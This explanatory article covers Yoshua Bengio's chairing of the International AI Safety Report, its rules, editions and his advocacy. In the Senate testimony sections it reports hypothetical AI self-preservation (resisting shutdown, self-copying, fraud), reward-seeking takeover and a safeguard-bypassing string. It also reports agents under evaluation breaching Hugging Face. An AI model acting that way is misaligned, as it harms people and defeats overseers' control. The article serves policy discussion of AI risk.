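# Yoshua Bengio's advocacy while chairing the International AI Safety Report

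## The report, its chair and the order of events

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He was one of the few researchers who kept working on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, before it became the basis of nearly all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for that work, and according to his website he is the most cited living scientist in any field. He founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, was its scientific director until 2025, and is still an adviser there. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI, and he is now its co-president and scientific director.

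Since November 2023 Bengio has also chaired the International AI Safety Report (the Report). It reviews published research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and AI agents that can do many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose, and methods for reducing those risks. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science for governments. Sunak (2023) drew that comparison in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* when he announced the Report on 2 November 2023, the last day of the UK-hosted summit at Bletchley Park.

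According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the Report would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, and would identify where more research was most needed. It would inform policy but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Its intended readers are ministers and officials who have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is conclusive. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

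### Who commissioned it and who supports it

The UK, as host of the summit, commissioned Bengio to chair the Report. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, he said he was honoured that the British government had appointed him. The other parties at Bletchley agreed to support the work. With the UK, they made up 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* was therefore describing political backing when it mentioned a mandate from more than 30 countries.

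The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology provides most of the practical support. The Secretariat, the staff who run the process, is based in the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). For the second edition it had fourteen named members, nine at the UK institute and five at Mila. The Crown holds the copyright. The UK undertook to provide the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and in February 2026 it was still at the UK institute. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), officials state that neither government nor industry influenced the content, though this is the sponsor's own claim.

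Governments and international organisations also nominate people, but only to the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and made up about a third of the contributors to the 2025 edition. The Chair appoints the writers. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) overstates the number of nominees when it describes a team of 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD" (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries). The share of nominees was a little higher for the 2024 interim edition. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counted 32 nominees and 26 senior advisers among more than 70 contributors.

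The United States was among the parties at Bletchley, and in January 2025 British officials named it as a country that had nominated experts. It is not on the list of nominating countries and organisations that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026.

### The editions

Older documents use other names for the Report. At Bletchley it was called the "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024, ministers renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. That day they also presented the Expert Advisory Panel and the Report's rules, and said the first edition would come out in two parts.

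The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* appeared on 17 May 2024, days before the next AI summit, in Seoul. Its summary emphasises that experts disagreed about how fast capabilities would advance and whether humanity might lose control of AI with catastrophic results. The full report followed on 29 January 2025 under its present name, before a summit in Paris that February. Its topics included cyberattacks, loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it), bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

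According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), members of the team argued that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", and they published two short supplements in the autumn of 2025. The first Key Update, of 15 October, covered changes since January. Bengio described it in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* as a bridge to the next full edition. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, is dated 25 November in the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but nobody could yet tell how well the frameworks worked.

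The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), shortly before a summit in India. It is about 220 pages long and narrower in scope than the first. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. This brings the Report closer to the dangers Bengio talks about in public. His explanation in the foreword is that the team consulted widely and that a narrower scope would complement other assessments, such as the one by the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

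In mid-November 2026 the February edition was still the current one on Bengio's home page. His tenure has been a matter of instalments. Sunak announced him in 2023 as chair of the "inaugural report". In January 2025 the UK said he would carry on for 2025. The second edition names him as Chair, and on his website, as it stood on 16 November 2026, he still "chairs" the Report, in the present tense. That is good evidence that he holds the post now. It is no appointment to a third edition, which the home page does not mention. (He has also become co-chair of the UN panel, a separate body; Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) gives him that title on 1 July 2026.)

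### Before and after the appointment

Three of Bengio's best-known public actions on AI risk came before he became chair. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May he signed the one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. On 25 July he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. The UK announced his appointment on 2 November.

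| Date | The Report | Bengio outside the Report |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Does not yet exist | Signs the pause letter |
| May 2023 | Does not yet exist | Signs the extinction-risk statement |
| 25 July 2023 | Does not yet exist | Testifies to the US Senate |
| 2 November 2023 | UK announces the Report, with Bengio as Chair | |
| 6 December 2023 | | Gives a written statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum |
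| 1 February 2024 | UK presents the Expert Advisory Panel and the rules | |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | |
| August 2024 | | Campaigns for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report; UK says Bengio will stay on for 2025 | |
| April 2025 | | Gives a TED talk on the dangers of AI agents |
| June 2025 | Second edition in its planning phase | Launches LawZero |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | |
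| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | |
| By 1 July 2026 | | Co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI |
| 23 September 2026 | | Publishes his speech to the UN Security Council |

His outside activity as Chair began with the Insight Forum statement, five weeks into the job. By then the UK had said publicly that the Report would make no policy recommendations, but it did not publish the detailed rules for another eight weeks. The SB 1047 campaign came after the first edition's interim report and five months before the full one. He launched LawZero during the planning phase of the second edition, which ran from February to July 2025.

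He has remained outspoken since. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the incident as a warning about how developers train such agents. Bengio wrote in *TIME* that the incident warranted stronger regulatory oversight. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that the companies building the most powerful systems admit the risks are catastrophic and have no convincing technical solution. In an article for Transformer, an AI news site, published under a headline calling on anyone who prioritised safety to leave, he invited employees of those companies to ask themselves whether their work was leading to a safer future.

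Bengio tries to mark which role he is speaking in. In his interview with Transformer for the February 2026 launch, he said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. A little later, speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, he said it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement. The reporter noted the switch, but a minister who skims the piece may well miss it.

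The order of events bears on the governments as well as on Bengio. By 2 November 2023 he had put his name to two widely reported statements and testified to the legislature of a country represented at Bletchley, so his views were well publicised. The UK government (2023) recorded, in its statement as chair of the summit, that the delegations agreed to support a report "led by the Turing Award-winning scientist Yoshua Bengio". In a press release at the summit's close it went further and wrote that countries had agreed he would lead it. Some delegations may not have read his work, but the governments that accepted him knew, or could easily have learned, that he thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and wanted states to act on it, so they cannot fairly say that he hid his views.

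Accepting a chair with known views does not mean sharing them, and it does not show that those views left his judgement unaffected. When governments agreed to the arrangement at Bletchley in November 2023, they could not have considered his support for SB 1047, which had not yet been introduced, or his position at LawZero, which he launched nineteen months later. They could have considered both afterwards. Five months into the SB 1047 campaign, the UK announced that he would stay on. The second edition's contributors' page lists LawZero beside his name, and also lists some 30 governments and international organisations as nominators of the panel that advises him. This is weaker evidence of consent than the agreement at Bletchley, because a government may keep sending an expert for many reasons, and its silence about LawZero does not show that anyone there had thought about it.

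## What the rules ask of the chair

The governments that accepted Bengio as chair knew his views. Most of the rules they could hold him to are in the 33 numbered clauses of the principles and procedures (UK government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). According to the UK government, the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on these rules. Bengio therefore had a say in the terms of his own job, and the panel accepted the clauses that allow him to overrule it.

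### Rules for the text

Clauses 4 to 11 concern the finished reports. Clause 5 calls for experts "across a breadth of views", and clause 6 calls for objectivity and impartiality in weighing the evidence. Because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review, clause 9 allows sources that have not been through it, but only if they are high quality.

Private interests come up only in clause 7, under which reports should be transparent about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". This covers the Chair, who is listed first among the contributors in every full edition. But the clause does not define an interest, and it provides no disclosure form, no one to review disclosures, and no procedure for contributors who should step back from part of the work. In practice, the editions print each contributor's institution beside their name.

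Bengio did cite conflicts of interest once, in his note at the end of the UK government's interim edition, to explain why the team had deliberately excluded private-sector representatives while taking advice from a few civil society organisations. He also invited both groups to submit evidence for the next edition. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* thanked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as reviewers, and the 2026 edition added OpenAI. Bengio's 2024 distinction was therefore between firms that sell AI and everyone else, and a nonprofit that builds AI does not fit neatly into either group.

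Under Clause 8, reports should state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge where and why they disagree, and present the debate objectively. This applies to disagreement in the "wider expert community", whatever the contributors themselves think. The clause probably constrains a chair with strong opinions more than any other clause does. A chair convinced that loss of control is a serious danger must still report that other experts doubt it, and why. The interim edition at least reported the disagreement. Its conclusion lists loss of control among the worst outcomes and immediately adds that experts have no consensus on how likely these outcomes are.

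Clause 11 requires policy neutrality: "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations." The ban on recommendations is much easier to check than neutrality, because anyone can search a text for recommendations. A report that makes none can still fail to be neutral through its choice of which risks to describe at length or which remedies to mention. It is also not always clear what counts as a recommendation. The interim edition argued in its conclusion, from the precautionary principle, that there was an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. That endorses no particular law, but a finance minister could reasonably read it as a recommendation.

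### What the Chair may say elsewhere

Clause 11 is about "reports", and none of the 33 clauses mentions the Chair's speeches, signatures, testimony or other jobs. Under the clauses about him, he oversees the Report from beginning to end, appoints people in line with the principles, chairs the panel's meetings and works towards consensus. The clauses don't set the length of his term or a procedure for removing him. Bengio breaks no written rule when he signs an open letter or campaigns for a bill.

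One can argue that this reading is too literal. Policy neutrality is meant to let ministers who disagree about regulation use the same report. If the person with the final say over its wording is campaigning for a particular law, some of them will discount what they read, however careful the text is. Clause 6 strengthens the argument because it calls for evidence to be weighed impartially, and Bengio settles disputes about that weighing.

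The literal reading still better describes what Bengio undertook. Officials knew how outspoken he was, and if they had wanted him to stop, they could have added a sentence to the rules. They might then have lost him as chair, since prominent scientists do not readily give up the right to speak about their own subject. Whether officials left the sentence out on purpose or never thought of it, the promise governments got covered only the report's text. Bengio's advocacy can make that promise harder to believe without breaking it.

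### The Chair's powers

Clause 16 gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for a report, and clause 17 gives him "final decision-making authority" over its scope, the membership of the writing group, and its content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints the senior advisers (clause 19) and chairs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel (clause 24), whose objections he rules on.

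The rules place some checks on the chair. The Secretariat advises him on whom to appoint and on making the report suitable for a policy audience. It also collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The panel must meet at least twice while a report is in preparation. The contributors' names must be public, so outsiders can judge whether the team is balanced. But nobody can reverse the chair's decisions, because the rules give no veto to the UK, the panel or the writers and provide for no appeal.

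In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. This independence protects the text from ministers who might want a finding removed, but it also leaves the Chair as the only person who can enforce policy neutrality. If a writer and an adviser disagree about whether a sentence describes evidence or recommends a policy, he decides.

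The later editions describe the work in more collective terms. According to the 2025 edition, the independent experts, "led by the Chair", collectively had full discretion over the content. According to the 2026 edition, the writing team had that discretion jointly. Both editions also repeat that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. Clause 17 gives him the final say, but the two descriptions can both be true because a group may write freely without its leader ever having to use that power.

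### Whether the rules still apply

That last point is less certain for the 2026 edition, because clause 15 limits the remaining clauses (16 to 33) to "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim edition and the first full one. Those clauses cover the Chair's powers, the panel's role and the handling of disputes. Under clause 14, the UK and its partners should review and update the rules before they publish further reports.

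No later version of the rules had appeared on the UK government's website by October 2025. The page that carries them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists one change after publication, made on 4 July 2025 to the list of panel members. It mentions the forthcoming second edition and still presents the 2024 rules as current, so officials seem to have kept using them. The Report has since moved to its own website, where a revision may have appeared.

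The gap does not affect the principles. Clause 11 comes before clause 15, so policy neutrality does not expire, and the 2026 edition restates that the Report "does not make specific policy recommendations". A literal reader could question the formal basis for the Chair's final say in 2026, and whether a panel member who disagreed with that edition still had the right to have the disagreement published. This looks more like untidy administration than anything worse. Still, clause 14 was the obvious occasion to add rules on outside interests or public advocacy. Such rules would have been relevant, because Bengio had campaigned for a bill and founded an organisation by the time the second edition came out.

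### Is it a consensus text?

In January 2025 the Report's contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's capabilities, its risks and the remedies. Any agreement they reached was on how to describe those disagreements. If the Report is called a consensus text, as the climate reports are, the term can therefore mean only that the contributors agree about the wording, not that experts agree about AI.

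The second meaning is closer, because the dispute procedure requires an attempt at consensus but allows the report to go ahead without it. The Chair and the Secretariat first try to bring the panel to consensus (clause 31). If panel meetings do not produce it, the Chair makes "a final decision on substance of the differing views" (clause 32). A near-final version then goes back to the panel, and any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix (clause 33). Only panel members have this right, although some of the writers and senior advisers know the research far better than a nominee from a ministry.

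Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, is the only person known to have used clause 33. He worked for Science Foundation Ireland, the state's research funder. The interim edition prints his two objections on a page headed "Differing views", just before the glossary.

Seoighe's first objection was to the report's tone, which he found "excessively negative". The report acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take it less seriously. His second objection was to omissions. He wanted later editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes. He also called the absence of human rights assessments before AI systems are developed and deployed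 a significant omission.

Only the first of the two objections, to the gloomy tone, fits a complaint that Bengio had imposed his own fears on the text, since a critic of his views would expect to find such a tone. The second was that the Report should cover more harms and say more about regulation, which would have taken it further into policy. The page does not record how the argument went. It shows that one of the 32 nominees objected to the tone of the published edition and that the team printed his objection in plain terms. It does not show that the other 31 were content, because clause 33 lets members record a disagreement but does not require it, and an official may have had reasons to let one pass.

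Seoighe later said that one of his concerns, fundamental rights, had been addressed. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview for the launch of the first full edition, he described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI researchers, who he said had been particularly vocal about the issue. He said that "in fairness, the team in the UK" had dealt with their objections in later versions. One of those researchers, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy, had joined the work. Seoighe said she was in the core writing group, but the 2025 edition lists her as a senior adviser. The interview includes no comment from him on the tone, though he defended the focus on risk, which he called the Report's job. The 2026 edition may have reversed some of the progress on rights, because its narrower scope leaves human rights to other assessments.

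Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" section in its table of contents. Clause 33 also permits footnotes, so the missing section does not prove that nobody objected. The panel's formal role had also shrunk by 2026. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the Chair on content and takes part in a search for consensus. According to the contributors' pages of the 2026 edition, it "provided technical feedback only", and neither the Report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The writers and the Chair considered the panel's comments, along with those of companies and civil society groups, and incorporated them "where appropriate".

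This protects governments, which can nominate an expert without appearing to commit to anything. It also makes "consensus text" a less accurate description than it was in 2024. Yet in July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel still listed promoting the findings in their own countries as a task for members, which is a lot to ask of people who gave only technical feedback. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The 2024 rules contain no procedure for governments to back a report.

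### The IPCC and the Pachauri case

When the UK government announced the rules, it said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They resemble the IPCC's practice in two ways. The IPCC also avoids making policy recommendations, and its procedures also let those who cannot agree record their differing views.

The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report have nearly opposite rules on who controls the text. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates revise it until no delegation objects, with the authors in the room to make sure that nothing contradicts the underlying chapters. This produces a consensus text that governments find hard to disown afterwards, but they can also water it down. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific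 Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The former UN negotiator Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, writes that all such bodies have to balance governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities against scientists' need for freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. The International AI Safety Report leans heavily towards the scientists, so a lot depends on the person who chairs them.

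The IPCC has already had a dispute about a chair's outside activities. Rajendra Pachauri led the panel from 2002 while running The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI) in New Delhi. Like Bengio, he tried to keep his roles separate in public. In August 2009 he told the news agency AFP that as chairman he could take no position on a proposed limit of 350 parts per million for carbon dioxide in the air, but that as a human being he fully supported it.

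That December the *Sunday Telegraph* alleged that he was making a fortune from links with companies that stood to gain from climate policy. TERI asked the accounting firm KPMG to examine his finances. KPMG found no evidence that he had profited personally from his advisory roles, as the companies' payments had gone to TERI, and in August 2010 the newspaper apologised. The review did less to settle whether the payments could have influenced him, because he ran TERI and a director's wish to see an institute prosper can also sway judgement.

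In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had no good evidence for a statement in its 2007 assessment that the Himalayan glaciers could be gone by 2035. The UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council's report of August 2010, *Climate Change Assessments*, called for a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy that would cover the chair and vice-chairs as well as the authors. It also recommended limiting a chair to a single assessment. It noted that critics had accused IPCC leaders of promoting specific climate policies in public, and warned that straying into advocacy could only damage the organisation's credibility. It asked for guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how.

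The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in May 2011, defines a conflict as a current professional, financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. It distinguishes this from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. A person who believes they are right, but has nothing to gain personally from being right, does not have a conflict. The policy addresses bias by balancing the author teams, and conflicts through disclosure on a confidential form that goes to a standing committee.

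By that standard, Bengio's belief that advanced AI may be catastrophic is a bias, and the way to manage it is to surround him with people who think differently, as clause 5 requires. A senior post at an organisation in the same field belongs on the form, but the Report had no form. The UK adopted the IPCC's policy neutrality and its recording of dissent, but left out its procedures for handling interests and its advice about advocacy, which had been public for more than a decade. Haste was a fair excuse in early 2024, when the first edition was due within months, but it is a weaker one for the second edition, two years later.

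The Pachauri case both helps and hurts Bengio's position. The most damaging accusation against Pachauri was false, and it harmed him even though he had kept none of the money. Yet the reviewers who came afterwards thought that even honest advocacy harmed the institution, and that a chair needed written rules, partly for his own protection.

### The UN panel

Since March 2026 Bengio has also worked under the rules of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's members elected him and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the panel, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their annual report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

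The resolution's rules on interests are stricter than the Report's. Candidates must disclose all conflicts when they are nominated and keep disclosing them if appointed. Unlike clause 7, the resolution gives examples, namely financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence. Bengio has less power at the UN than at the Report. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution does not give them final say over the text. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is based on "broad consensus" among the 40 members, none of whom is expected to endorse every point. The resolution has no rule about what members say elsewhere, so Bengio's UN role leaves him as free to advocate as his role at the Report does.

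The preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, makes no policy recommendations. According to Mila, Bengio and Ressa presented this as a way to keep the panel strictly evidence-based and its work from becoming politicised. Bengio has thus defended policy neutrality for a scientific report while pressing for policies under his own name. These positions are consistent if neutrality is required only of the document, but they mean that he accepts the danger the InterAcademy Council described and believes that keeping recommendations out of the text is enough to contain it.

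The two bodies overlap, so a minister should not count agreement between them as two independent findings. Besides Bengio, at least four of the panel's members have worked on the Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers. The UN text also uses the Report's term "evidence dilemma".

Tucker and colleagues, who research AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, doubt that the panel's safeguards are enough. The preliminary report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It does not explain how the panel settles its text when members disagree, or why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more room than the everyday harms of existing systems. That emphasis, they write, mirrors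 the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not name anyone, and they say that they do not doubt these members' integrity. Their complaint is that an outsider cannot tell a considered judgement about priorities from the effect of who happened to be in the room. (One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.)

They also ask whether governments filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. The UN partly answers this in its FAQ, which states that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Pressure over conflicts of interest has grown. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A charge against the panel is not in itself evidence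 against either co-chair. The individual declarations that Tucker and colleagues had requested in July would let readers check which members, if any, the charge applies to.

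## Open letters and statements to the US Senate

The Report's rules leave its chair free to campaign. Two documents Bengio wrote for the US Senate offer the easiest way to judge how far he used that freedom. He wrote the first in July 2023, three months before the UK appointed him, and the second that December, five weeks after his appointment. The second is on the whole no milder than the first, which suggests that the post did not make him more cautious.

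### The testimony of July 2023

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he presented to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July, starts with his revised estimate of when AI might reach human level, meaning at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks. Bengio had once thought this was between a few decades and a century away. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 led him to shorten his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. He told the senators that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, now thought the same.

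He did not think existing chatbots had reached that level. He thought researchers had mostly worked out the principles behind intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning, and his own work suggested to him that they might be close to finding those parts. He also did not expect progress to stop at the human level, because digital systems can learn from many sources at once and people can copy them between computers. He worried most about the short end of his range, around five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer to prepare.

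His central argument is that competence and goals are separate. He compared an AI system to a contractor, who can follow the letter of a contract and still defeat its purpose because no client can write down every circumstance. Similarly, an AI system might understand what its designers meant and still pursue what they actually specified. This is the alignment problem, which he told the subcommittee was unsolved. The separation also makes misuse easy, because anyone who can change a system's instructions can direct its competence to a harmful end.

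Bengio described three ways AI could cause harm. Someone might use it to design a pathogen or run a disinformation campaign. A system might cause unintended harm, as loan algorithms already do when they discriminate against people of colour. Or people might lose control of a system whose goal includes, or merely implies, staying switched on. Such a system may resist being turned off because it could not then finish its task. Designers tend to close loopholes only after a system has exploited them, and he doubted that they would get many chances to do so with a superhuman system.

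To show how software could do physical harm, Bengio asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. Would it be impossible for it to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, pay people to do things for it, or design a bioweapon? He argued that nobody could guarantee it would not do these things and that this was reason enough to act, though he did not claim that it would do them. Senators who think developers must show that a system is safe have already accepted most of Bengio's policy. His questions would do little to persuade those who want regulators to demonstrate a danger first, because the same questions can be asked about any machine assumed to be superhuman. Bengio conceded that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the most extreme risks, and said that he leaned towards prudence because the possible harm was so great.

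He then grouped the conditions for major harm into four factors that governments can influence:

- Access: who may work with powerful systems, under what procedures and oversight. He pointed out that very few people may fly passenger jets.
- Misalignment: how far a system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values.
- Raw intellectual power: how capable a system is, which depends on its algorithms, its computing power and its data.
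- Scope of actions: how much a system can affect the world, and how well society can limit the damage. An AI that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls the heating.

He called these "choke points", places where public policy could reduce the danger.

He made three main recommendations. First, he wanted national and international regulation "beyond voluntary guidelines", with mandatory independent audits and criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He wanted scrutiny to exceed that in pharmaceuticals, transport or nuclear power, and countries to use trade barriers to make others comply. Second, he asked for far more research on AI safety and governance, open to everyone. Third, he wanted immediate work on countermeasures against rogue AI, in a network of secure laboratories under multilateral oversight, led by neutral bodies, ideally non-profit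 and non-governmental. LawZero, which he launched two years later, bears some resemblance to such bodies. He cited the UK's AI taskforce as an example of how to begin. That autumn it became the institute that now houses the Report's Secretariat.

A further, more detailed list of twelve measures included licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, a register of models trained above a certain amount of computing power, and limits on who could obtain source code and trained models. It also included strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems that might develop goals of their own, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. Outside AI laboratories, Bengio suggested tying social media and email accounts to a person who had registered with an ID, and monitoring what biotechnology companies share and make. He also called for a worldwide treaty and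 a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The Insight Forum statement of December 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. Bengio wrote *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for the 6 December forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It is shorter and more direct than the testimony.

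He wrote that he, Hinton and LeCun expected artificial general intelligence in a few years to a few decades. He defined it as autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. In July the upper end had been a couple of decades, so his timeline had not become more alarming. The two documents define the milestone a little differently, so the change may not mean much.

He was firmer about the danger. He accepted that nobody could be fully confident about dangers that had not been reproduced in a laboratory, but wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He gave three reasons why an AI system might develop harmful goals. Someone might tell it to put its own survival first. Developers do not know how to build in safety constraints reliably, and researchers had already found a string of characters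 that bypassed ChatGPT's. Developers also train systems by rewarding good behaviour, so a capable enough system might pursue the reward itself and take control from its operators to secure it. He added that people might also lose control gradually, without any rebellion, as competition pushed organisations to hand over more decisions to faster, cheaper machines.

Bengio's primary recommendation was that developers of systems that could be catastrophically dangerous, through misuse or loss of control, should have to demonstrate safety before full training and again before deployment. He compared this with medicine, where the company has to show that a new drug is safe. He also recommended that the government be able to stop the development or deployment of advanced models, and that it require an irreversible off-switch that the regulator could trigger. The switch was partly an answer to the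 common objection that a developer can always unplug a misbehaving system. He wrote that an unscrupulous developer might not want to, and that an honest one might be making too much money from the system.

Regulators usually cannot tell in advance what an AI system will be able to do, so Bengio proposed treating the computing power used to train it as a rough sign of danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the largest models to report them. Bengio called the order an important first step but noted that it imposed no controls. He wrote that governments should know where the most advanced models and the hardware to train them are, just as they know where uranium is. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be released for anyone to download. This was among his more contentious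 proposals, because many researchers regard open release as the main protection against a few firms controlling AI.

The second recommendation was for research on alignment and for "aligned, defensive AIs" to protect people if regulation failed. Bengio suggested several government-funded non-profit laboratories in different liberal democracies, working at the frontier and sharing information. If one of their systems fell into the wrong hands or escaped control, the others could help defend against it. This went further than the laboratories for countermeasures proposed in July, because governments would themselves pay for frontier AI. He acknowledged that this could set off another race, and wanted boards that included civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries.

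The statement has fewer and more precise proposals than the testimony. Bengio dropped the ID checks and biotechnology monitoring, and replaced the UN agency with a general call for international agreements, which might shut countries that refuse to sign out of the AI supply chain. The burden of proof, which was implicit in his July testimony, became his first demand.

In the statement, Bengio mentions neither the Report nor his position as its chair. His description is the same as in July: full professor at the Université de Montréal, founder and scientific director of Mila, and co-recipient of the Turing Award. The omission is defensible because he was not writing for the Report, and senators who saw the title on the cover might have thought that some 30 governments endorsed his off-switch proposal. But senators had reason to know that the UK had just asked him to lead a policy-neutral review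 of the same subject, and he could have added one sentence saying so and explaining that he was writing for himself.

### What he signed as Chair, 2024 and 2025

The first major publication, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, three days after the Report's interim edition and on the eve of the Seoul summit. Bengio was its first author and Hinton a co-author. It called on governments to set up well-funded oversight bodies that could act quickly, mandate stricter risk assessments and require developers to show that their systems were safe. It also called on technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In the University of Oxford's press release (2024), one co-author complained that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do.

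Bengio already held these views before his appointment, as he and his co-authors had circulated an earlier version shortly before it, in October 2023. The timing was still awkward, because delegates could have read two documents on their way to Seoul: the interim report, which stated that experts had no consensus on how likely loss of control was, and a paper with Bengio as first author that called for legislation. The paper listed his university and Mila as his affiliations.

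"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter of 4 June 2024, was addressed to AI companies. In it, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff to criticise their employers over risks. They also asked for an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise not to retaliate against people who went public when other channels had failed. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter without adding comments of their own.

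That August he also wrote in support of California's SB 1047. In September he signed a statement from a meeting in Venice, part of a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the other signatories included Dawn Song of Berkeley and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fortune (2024) reported their warning that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". They asked each country to create an authority to respond to AI incidents and risks, and wanted these authorities to cooperate. In the longer term they wanted an international body to prevent the development of dangerous models.

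The Manhattan Declaration followed on 22 September 2024, after a meeting at the UN. Bengio co-sponsored it with Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and 21 researchers and policy experts signed. Mila identified Bengio as its founder and scientific director. The declaration sets out ten principles for developing and governing AI under the heading "inclusive global scientific understanding", which makes it the text from these years closest to the Report's purpose.

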